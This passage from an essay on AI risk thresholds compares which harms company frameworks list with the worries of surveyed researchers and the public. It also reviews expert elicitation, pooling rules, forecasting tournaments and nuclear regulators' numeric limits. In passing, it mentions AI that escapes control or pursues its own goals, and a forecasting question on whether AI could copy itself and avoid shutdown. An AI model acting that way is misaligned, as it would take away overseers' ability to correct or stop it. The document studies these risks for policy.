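An expert's probability estimate affects a threshold only if somebody has already listed the harm as catastrophic. Company lists are short and similar. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. Most developers also cover cyberattacks, and some cover manipulation or models that escape human control. None of them has a threshold for job losses, discrimination or the concentration of power.

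OpenAI's treatment of manipulation suggests that which harms count as catastrophic depends partly on who writes the list. Its first framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion as a danger, but the 2025 version left persuasion to other company policies. OpenAI took up harmful manipulation again in 2026, in the framework it wrote partly to satisfy the EU's code of practice, because the experts who drafted the code had included it. But those experts did not add unemployment or discrimination to the risks that every signatory must assess, although they had consulted widely.

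### What researchers and the public worry about

A survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London gives some idea of which harms a larger group of specialists would name. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 researchers who had written AI papers, and they analyzed the 4,260 usable responses in a March 2026 paper. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

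| Greatest worry | Share of answers | Closest harm on company lists |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Weapons and cyberattacks, in part |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Unclear |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | Manipulation, in part |
| Jobs | 7.1% | None |
| Bias | 4.5% | None |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Loss of control |
| Power concentration | 3.9% | None |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Loss of control |

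O'Donovan and colleagues emphasize how few people named existential risk, but that figure depends on how they divided the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, the largest category, though the true total could be lower because one answer could count in several categories. Karanam, the team's main coder, acknowledged in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the sorting involved subjective judgment.

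The team also had no separate category for engineered pandemics. An answer about "bad actors" could refer to phone scams or biological weapons, and Karanam found that few respondents gave specific examples. The survey therefore can't show how many researchers share the companies' main fears.

Asking people for their greatest worry also doesn't measure how likely they think a harm is or how much risk they would accept. A researcher who names misinformation may still think the chance of extinction is far too high. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and the median answer to one version of the question was 5%.

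O'Donovan and colleagues criticize that survey for treating researchers as forecasters and masking their uncertainty. The complaint is reasonable, but setting a risk threshold requires a probability, and asking people what worries them most doesn't supply one. Fewer than one in twelve people replied to O'Donovan's own survey, and the team acknowledges that those who did were probably not typical. They also answered when models were much worse at biology and hacking than they are now.

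Researchers and the British public agreed more about AI's harms than about its benefits. Disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime were the top three harms for both groups, which chose from a list that Britain's Office for National Statistics had used in 2023. But 36% of the public thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with under 1% of researchers. Under the release rule, a group that expects smaller benefits has a lower B and so a stricter threshold. Replacing researchers with the public might therefore change how strict a limit is more than which harms it covers. The comparison is rough, since the researchers worked in 92 countries and both groups could pick only from the harms on the list.

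*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected the fears of 330 Americans in their own words. Fewer jobs came up most often, with 144 mentions, compared with 66 for irresponsible use, 55 for misinformation and 49 for AI becoming uncontrollable. Biological weapons did not appear as a separate theme. That is a reason to consult specialists, who know about dangers that most people would not think of unprompted. But a panel of those Americans would almost certainly have put jobs on the list of catastrophic harms.

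### A public exercise with OpenAI

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an early attempt to give the public a say. In June 2023 the organization asked 1,000 Americans what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe for the public. Participants saw two statements at a time and chose the one they preferred. The organizers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, and participants added the other 44, including the five most popular. The top statement warned against relying too much on technology that people do not understand, and the second called for sufficient regulation.

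When the statements were grouped by subject, those about oversight, understanding and governance scored higher on average than those about any particular harm. Among the harms, misuse ranked first, followed by unreliable performance and then advanced AI, including AI "taking over". Discrimination and social and economic harms such as job losses ranked lower. This ranking is closer to the companies' lists than the 330 Americans' fears were, although "misuse" included scams and misinformation as well as biological weapons.

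The organizers influenced the result by writing two-thirds of the statements and removing those they thought nobody could act on, including one that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. OpenAI had promised only to consider the findings and respond. It agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, but none of its frameworks since then has included a threshold for it.

### A ranking by specialists

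*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what other experts would choose. This MIT-led study asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds in late 2025. Only 4% of those who gave an employer worked for a frontier AI company. For each risk, the specialists divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable such as a global collapse of democracy.

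On average, the panel put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21%, and from concentrated power at 18%, if governments and companies took no new precautions. It estimated that cost-effective safeguards would reduce these to 12% and 11%. With the same safeguards, it put the chance of catastrophe from environmental harm at 12% and from inequality and unemployment at 11%, both above the 9% for AI that pursues its own goals. A list of catastrophic harms based on these estimates would keep weapons and cyberattacks but add at least the concentration of power.

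The ranking is only a rough guide, partly because the specialists estimated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, and people who study a danger may be unusually worried about it. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm. The definition of catastrophe also treats $100 billion in losses as equal to a million deaths. If preventing one death is worth about $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, $100 billion corresponds to only 10,000 deaths. Unemployment could therefore count as catastrophic at a much lower level of harm than a pandemic.

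The panel also disagreed on priorities. When all the specialists could choose three top concerns from the full list, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 26.8% chose it, followed by concentrated power at 23.5%. A company could recruit several qualified panels from this group and get a different list from each.

### Whether talk of extinction displaces other harms

Some critics also think that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. The editors of *Nature* made this complaint in 2023, according to *Big bang, low bar*. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential threats, while others read about present harms or benefits, or read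 nothing. All then rated various outcomes of AI.

In the first and third experiments, the existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

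Participants in the third experiment also rated the potential impact of existential risks about the same as that of present ones, which is strange if they took "existential" literally. A ten-point scale may be too narrow to show how much worse extinction would be, or participants may not have really imagined it.

The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make ordinary readers forget about bias. They do not show whether the same is true of institutions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions. Unlike a reader, who can worry about two risks at once, a company has to divide its testers' time between areas such as virology and discrimination in hiring.

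### Whether the lists follow dread

The people who write the lists may pick the harms that seem most dreadful and least familiar, the two factors that Slovic and his colleagues extracted from their surveys. This is hard to test because nobody seems to have published ratings of individual AI harms on both factors. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* reports ratings of 1,004 sources of risk on nine of the usual scales, but "artificial intelligence" is a single entry, so its ratings don't distinguish between harms such as a pandemic and a biased loan decision. Brauner and colleagues asked about the risk and benefit of many separate uses of AI, but not about dread. The closest ratings are for older hazards such as nerve-gas accidents and nuclear war, which both scored high on dread on Slovic's 1987 map.

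The placements below are therefore rough judgments of dread, based on qualities such as deadliness and lack of control, and of unfamiliarity, based on qualities such as novelty and delayed effects.

| Harm | On company lists? | Dread | Unfamiliarity | Sudden or hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | High | Medium | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | High | Low | Yes |
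| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | Most | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Loss of control | Some | High | High | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Most | Low | High | Possibly |
| Nuclear weapons | Some | High | Low | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons in war | No | High | Medium | Yes |
| Concentration of power | No | Medium | Medium | Possibly |
| Job losses | No | Medium | Medium | Mostly not |
| Misinformation | No | Low | Low | Mostly not |
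| Discrimination | No | Low | Low | Mostly not |

Dread explains fairly well which harms appear in the table. Unfamiliarity does not, since chemical weapons are more than a century old and AI companies still list them. But dread does not explain every case. Nuclear war is among the most dreaded hazards in the literature, yet OpenAI's 2025 framework treats nuclear weapons only as a subject for further research, and Anthropic has no threshold for them. Automated AI research sounds like good news to many people, yet both companies have a threshold for it.

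### Sudden, irreversible and measurable harms

OpenAI's own explanation accounts for those cases better. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, severe, measurable, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means that nobody could have caused the harm in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.

Nuclear weapons probably do not qualify because a chatbot cannot supply enriched uranium, so its advice adds little. Automated research can qualify because people might be unable to regain control of AI that improved itself quickly. Job losses could be large enough to qualify, since OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but they usually build up over years, and governments can soften them. The requirement that a harm be measurable also favors dangers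 that a tester can trace to one model. A laboratory can test whether a model helps someone grow a virus, but not whether it will make a few companies too powerful, which depends on laws, markets and other companies' models.

Neither explanation accounts for the omission of autonomous weapons, which seem dreadful and can kill suddenly. Companies may consider military use a matter for governments. Some AI companies also sell to armed forces, which gives them a commercial reason not to list these weapons.

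The five criteria may fit the list better because OpenAI chose them to suit dangers it already had in mind. It was already tracking cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy in 2023, before it published the criteria. Many of its staff came from a community that had worried about engineered pandemics and runaway AI for years. The criteria also overlap with dread, because people usually dread severe and irreversible harms.

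Giving priority to sudden harms over gradual ones is a defensible value judgment. If a model slowly makes hiring less fair, a company or regulator can notice and change course, but nobody can recall a virus. That reasoning works less well for concentrated power, which may grow slowly and still be very hard to undo. A specialist in the MIT study called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that build AI are often best placed to profit from it. Under OpenAI's criteria, such a harm could count as irremediable but would still be left off the list because the criteria also require harms to be measurable.

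### What a broader list would require

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) covered only dangers from malicious use in their first draft of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, in November 2024. They widened it after workshops with people from universities, industry, civil society and government, and after a new draft of the EU's code. The final version defines intolerable risk to include severe harm to human rights, equality and the economy, and proposes thresholds for discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as for weapons and cyberattacks. Broader consultation seems to have changed the list, but it still leaves out environmental harm, which the MIT panel rated as highly as weapons once safeguards were in place.

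For discrimination, Raman and colleagues suggest regular audits that compare outcomes between groups, and say that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity. Suppose a bank uses a model to judge loans and approves 95% of applicants from one group and 80% from another. The ratio of approval rates is 0.84, which is within that range, but the ratio of refusal rates, 20% to 5%, is 4, which is far outside it. Someone has to decide which ratio matters. The developer can't calculate either one before release, because both depend on the bank's applicants and on how the bank uses the model.

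The threshold for job losses is harder still to apply. A system would cross it if it could displace "a substantial number of jobs" without adequate measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups with no means to live. The same model could be tolerable in a country with generous unemployment benefits and intolerable in its neighbor, a difference that no test of the model would reveal. Raman and colleagues themselves say that a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same answer, and this one is not nearly that specific.

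The existing thresholds don't meet that standard either. Anthropic's chemists gave very different ratings to the same model's help with weapons, and METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether AI had doubled the pace of research. If companies can set a threshold for automated research while admitting that it is hard to apply, the difficulty of measuring concentrated power is a weak reason to ignore it altogether.

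Still, stopping a release is a poor response to some harms on the broader list. A model that discriminates in lending may translate documents well, and a regulator can forbid the first use without blocking the second. Raman and colleagues recommend restricting a particular use when its risks are too uncertain, and say that crossing a threshold need not always halt development. Banning one use would do much less to limit concentrated power, because a company could gain that power from thousands of uses that are each harmless.

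## Whether better elicitation can correct expert estimates

A risk threshold needs a probability for each listed harm, and for AI that probability comes mainly from people's judgment. Expert elicitation is a structured method for getting such estimates from experts and combining them. It can reduce some common problems with group estimates, such as a confident colleague swaying everyone else, people reading the question differently, or people giving ranges that are far too narrow. It is much less clear that elicitation can correct for the experts' values or improve an estimate that nobody will be able to check.

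### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a question separately and anonymously, usually giving reasons. A facilitator sends everyone a summary, the experts revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior expert to disagree with a famous one. But experts may move toward the middle of the group just because it is the middle, so agreement at the end does not show that they learned anything.

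The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi that does not aim for agreement. Each expert studies the evidence and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. The group then meets to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. Everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organizers combine these mathematically.

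Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who have shown that they judge uncertainty well. As *Expert Elicitation* explains, the experts answer both the questions the organizers care about and calibration questions, which come from the experts' own field and have known answers. In the usual version, an expert gives three figures for each question, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being above the true value.

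Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* describes how two scores then determine the expert's weight. The calibration score measures how often the truth fell where the expert said it would. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below her lowest figure about once, above her highest about once, and in each of the two ranges between about nine times. The score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. If the truth fell in the four ranges 3, 7, 7 and 3 times, the score is about 0.10. If it fell in each range five times, the score is about 0.00014, because half the true answers lay outside a range that should have contained 90% of them.

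The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so that experts can't score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, and experts below a calibration cutoff get no weight. In practice, calibration matters far more than information. The two experts in the example differ in calibration by a factor of about 750, and a difference in information would almost never be large enough to offset that.

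### Evidence that the methods help

Some evidence supports all three methods on questions whose answers can be checked. Rowe and Wright found in 1999 that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two. In 2016 Anca Hanea and colleagues found that discussion under IDEA improved accuracy.

In a study of the classical model, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared several ways of combining expert estimates against a baseline, the equally weighted average of the experts' central figures. Weighting the experts by performance and combining their full ranges reduced prediction error by 58%. Combining the full ranges with equal weights reduced it by 29%, so a company could get about half the benefit without scoring its experts.

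Weighting experts by their performance on test questions beat weighting them equally in 32 of 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. That comparison used the same questions that had set the weights, so it probably overstates the benefit somewhat. Researchers can rarely test the method on new questions, because people usually turn to elicitation when no data exist.

That problem is worse for AI catastrophes. Even if a company asked its experts calibration questions about benchmark scores or the number of cyberattacks last year, it could not check whether those who answered well were also good at estimating the chance of an unprecedented pandemic.

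### Why the pooling rule matters

Suppose three experts put the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, and a company's limit is 2%.

| Pooling rule | Combined estimate | Within the 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.0% | No |
| Median | 1% | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 1.3% | Yes |
| Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 2.4% | No |

Each rule has a reasonable defense. If one of the experts is right and the company has no idea which, the chance of a catastrophe is the arithmetic mean. The median protects against one careless or strategic answer, but it would be the same if the third expert had said 90%. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three numbers. It treats the difference between 0.1% and 1% the same as the difference between 1% and 10%, which suits people who think in orders of magnitude, but a single answer of zero makes the estimate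 zero.

The weighted result is fragile, even though it looks more scientific. The third expert has only 10% of the weight but accounts for 2 of the 2.4 percentage points. Cutting that weight to 8%, and sharing the difference between the others in the same two-to-one ratio, would bring the estimate just below the limit.

In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, one question about extinction had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Choosing between the median and the mean requires deciding how much weight to give a worried minority, and someone who mainly fears missing a catastrophe has a reason to prefer the mean. A company that decides how to combine the estimates after seeing them can use that choice to get the result it wants.

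### From benchmark scores to probabilities

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried IDEA on one of the hardest parts of setting a threshold, turning a test score into an estimate of real-world danger. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) imagined a criminal group that breaks into a large American company, installs malware and steals data or demands a ransom. They divided the attack into six steps and asked experts how likely the group was to succeed at one of them, making and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had earlier put this probability at 25% without AI.

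The experts considered five hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each exercise, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with an AI model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder. Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

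That last range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two discussion groups that reached different conclusions. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a capable model would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware work is much messier than isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

In the fourth exercise, for which the published estimates come from five people, discussion seems to have pushed the two groups further apart. The first group's average rose from 52% to 58% after discussion, while the second's stayed at about 33%. The gap grew from 18 points to 25, even though agreement within each group improved. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but either group alone would have given a misleading impression of consensus.

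Discussion also helped one expert, who lowered their estimate for the easiest exercise from 75% to 30%, probably after realizing what the question meant. Murray and colleagues still had to exclude two people's answers because of misunderstandings. The experts had only 15 minutes per exercise, and some felt pushed to raise their estimates with each exercise because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

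*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives experts more time to make two rounds of estimates and lets them work on their own schedules. But its risk models often contain tens of quantities, and experts have to estimate each one for five levels of AI capability. Errors can also multiply. If experts put three successive probabilities at twice their true values, the combined probability is eight times its true value.

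### When people who disagreed had to argue

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also tested whether longer argument would make estimates converge. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts alone and then in teams. Nobody could yet score forecasts for 2100, so the institute offered bonuses to people who gave persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

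The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds. The median expert's final estimate was a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, thought this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence like ideal statisticians. They thought it made more sense if participants had looked for evidence that confirmed their views, knowing that distant forecasts were unlikely to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

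The format and the participants may also have mattered. Some participants who commented on the announcement blamed slow written discussions among mostly anonymous teammates. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Experts were also more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup (42%, compared with 9% of superforecasters), so the gap between the two groups' estimates may partly reflect who joined each group.

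The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

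| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Even the small change in estimates had little to do with persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

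The groups understood each other, since each could summarize the other's arguments well. Both expected AI to outperform humans at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

These disagreements rested on different starting assumptions. The skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and compared AI to the arrival of humans, which had driven many less intelligent species to extinction. These assumptions differ from the cultural worldviews Kahan measured, so a panel with equal numbers of egalitarians and individualists could still divide the same way.

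Participants also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Another informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought it more likely that people would take a peer's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence than that they would just follow their friends.

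Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have done somewhat better at changing participants' minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars reported some change in their beliefs, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said the answer was complicated.

Disagreement about the probability matters less if the limit is low enough. One skeptic wrote that a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance. If society's limit for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 0.1%, both groups' final median estimates would exceed it.

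### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did that July. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

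That counts in the experts' favor on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts did so by more. Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that existing trends would continue, but the median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-run risk, which is a serious problem for using Cooke's model to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. The most accurate forecasters did not share a view of that risk, so an estimate weighted by accuracy could depend heavily on which few people happened to score best.

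New evidence may change people's minds more than argument does. The Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since 2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts that panelists made nine months apart of AI's importance by 2040, on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. Continued progress in AI probably explains much of the change, though this cannot be proved from the survey.

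The panel also gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In May and June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Separate forecasts help to distinguish disagreement about how fast AI will advance from disagreement about how dangerous it would then be.

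### Forecasts of biological risk

Forecasts of biological risk can be tied more closely to test results. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. A company could use that fivefold increase to link a test result to a risk threshold, but the link would still depend on the experts' judgment of what the result means, as the hacking estimates did.

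The Forecasting Research Institute's later study *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* found that superforecasters had predicted the results of an experiment more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. In the experiment, which began in mid-2025, the research organization Active Site randomly assigned novices to do laboratory work with or without AI models. Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026 that access to the models made no significant difference to whether the 153 participants completed a core set of tasks.

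After the forecasters saw the results and one another's estimates, their forecasts of biological risk converged notably, and most slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They converged more than the participants in either project on existential risk, but it is unclear how much of this came from the experiment and how much from seeing others' estimates. Forecasts that converge could still be wrong. The forecasters thought the chance of an outbreak would only double even if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. No laboratory trial can confirm that estimate, because the chance of an outbreak also depends on how many people would attempt an attack.

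### How wording and setting move estimates

The 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues shows how much estimates can depend on the question. The median estimate for the probability of human extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general was 5%. When the question asked only about extinction or disempowerment resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%, even though the question was narrower.

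Answers about timing varied even more. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the later date probably reflects the wording more than the researchers' beliefs about AI.

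Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said he had declined because many of the questions seemed to come from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the survey still left out conferences on AI ethics. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers were concerned about existential risk. The low response rate makes it hard to know what the whole field thinks, but it matters less for comparing the wordings, because the survey assigned versions of the questions at random.

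The public's estimates of extinction risk depended heavily on the answer format. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its tournament, the median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages and one in 15 million when they answered in odds, about 750,000 times lower. The two formats also came with different examples of other risks, which may have caused some of the difference. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format would have less effect on experts with settled views and superforecasters used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would be enough to change whether a model exceeded a limit.

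Careful organizers can also misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* and the accompanying report after readers noticed a problem with a question about scenarios for AI progress. The institute had asked people to predict how the panel would later judge events, not to say what they themselves thought would happen.

Estimates can also change in an evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, and then took questions. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys both before and after.

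Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. That exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad ranges and each median is the midpoint of the range chosen by the middle person. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, as 29 people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same. The question also asked people to assume that companies would develop AI largely without outside interference, which may have raised the estimates.

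The people who knew least about the arguments changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about them raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two of them lowered theirs. This fits the tournament, where people with more settled views barely changed their estimates over months. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. A panel of newcomers might therefore produce a higher or lower estimate depending on who briefed them.

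### Protecting a panel from its own values

Organizers could also try to limit the influence of panelists' values by balancing the panel, hiding information that might bias it, or fixing its decision rule beforehand. Other fields have used all three methods, but no published study seems to have tested any of them on an AI threshold.

A 1972 American law requires many federal advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in the viewpoints they represent. Balance may make a committee fairer without making its estimates more accurate. Feng Shi and colleagues found in 2019 that politically mixed groups of Wikipedia editors tended to produce higher-quality articles than one-sided groups. This is only indirect evidence that balance improves estimates, because writing an encyclopedia article is very different from estimating the chance of a pandemic. In Bao's survey, values explained little of the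 variation in AI scientists' risk scores, so balance might change an AI panel's average only slightly. Someone would also have to decide whether the panel should reflect AI scientists, who lean left, or the population as a whole.

Much stronger evidence supports blind scoring. In 2012, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed medical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36%, measured by the odds ratio.

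An AI company could apply the same idea to tests of help with weapons. It could take plans that people wrote using the new model, an older model or no AI, remove anything that identified the source, and send them in a mixed batch to specialists for scoring. A grader who expected the new model to be dangerous, or hoped it was safe, would then find it harder to favor that result. Blinding would not help with choosing the scenario or deciding what score is too high, and some graders might recognize a model's writing style.

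Evidence from medicine also supports stating rules in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Researchers were then required to register their main outcome before starting a trial, and only two of the 25 trials published later found a significant benefit. Other things changed over the same period, but the drop suggests that some earlier researchers had picked the outcomes that looked best.

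Before anyone tested a model against an AI threshold, the company would publish its limit, its wording of the question, its pooling rule and the action it would take. This would have helped when Anthropic measured how much AI had sped up its research, because reasonable methods could put the result on either side of the threshold. It would also have answered Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic had not said what score would change its judgment of Mythos 5.2. A new model may do something the rule does not cover, so the company would need a way to override the rule, preferably with an outside assessor's agreement and a published reason.

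## How a society can set an acceptable level of risk

A company that publishes its risk limit before testing a model still needs a basis for choosing that limit. Nuclear and chemical regulators faced this problem decades ago, and several of them set numerical limits. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In the older industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to show that they meet the standard, whereas AI companies mostly do both themselves.

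### How regulators chose their numbers

American law required nuclear regulators to provide "adequate protection" but didn't define the term, and for decades the regulators did not say how much risk it allowed. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential commission told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its safety objectives better. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the seven years of work that followed. An advisory committee of reactor specialists proposed trial limits in 1980. Chauncey Starr, who had earlier tried to infer acceptable risk from accident records, suggested an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, about the level of everyday risks that people normally accept. The NRC held two workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, asked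 for public comments on a draft, and tried out a revised version for two years.

Under the final goals of 1986, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any person's life or health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity. The commission turned these goals into two numerical limits. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their fatal cancer risk from all other causes. Americans then had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first limit is about 1 in 2 million a year.

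The commission chose 0.1% because it expected that people living near a plant would have "no special concern" at that level. It also said that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant, so the figure was based as much on what would reassure people as on what would be dangerous. The commission left sabotage out of the 1983 version because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. AI regulators could not easily leave out deliberate attacks, which are central to the companies' threat models.

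Britain's numbers came out of a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, wrote in his 1986 report that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE published the guidelines in 1988 and revised them after a second inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point.

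HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk if they live with it for the sake of a benefit and expect someone to keep reducing it, whereas they accept a risk if they are content to leave it as it is.

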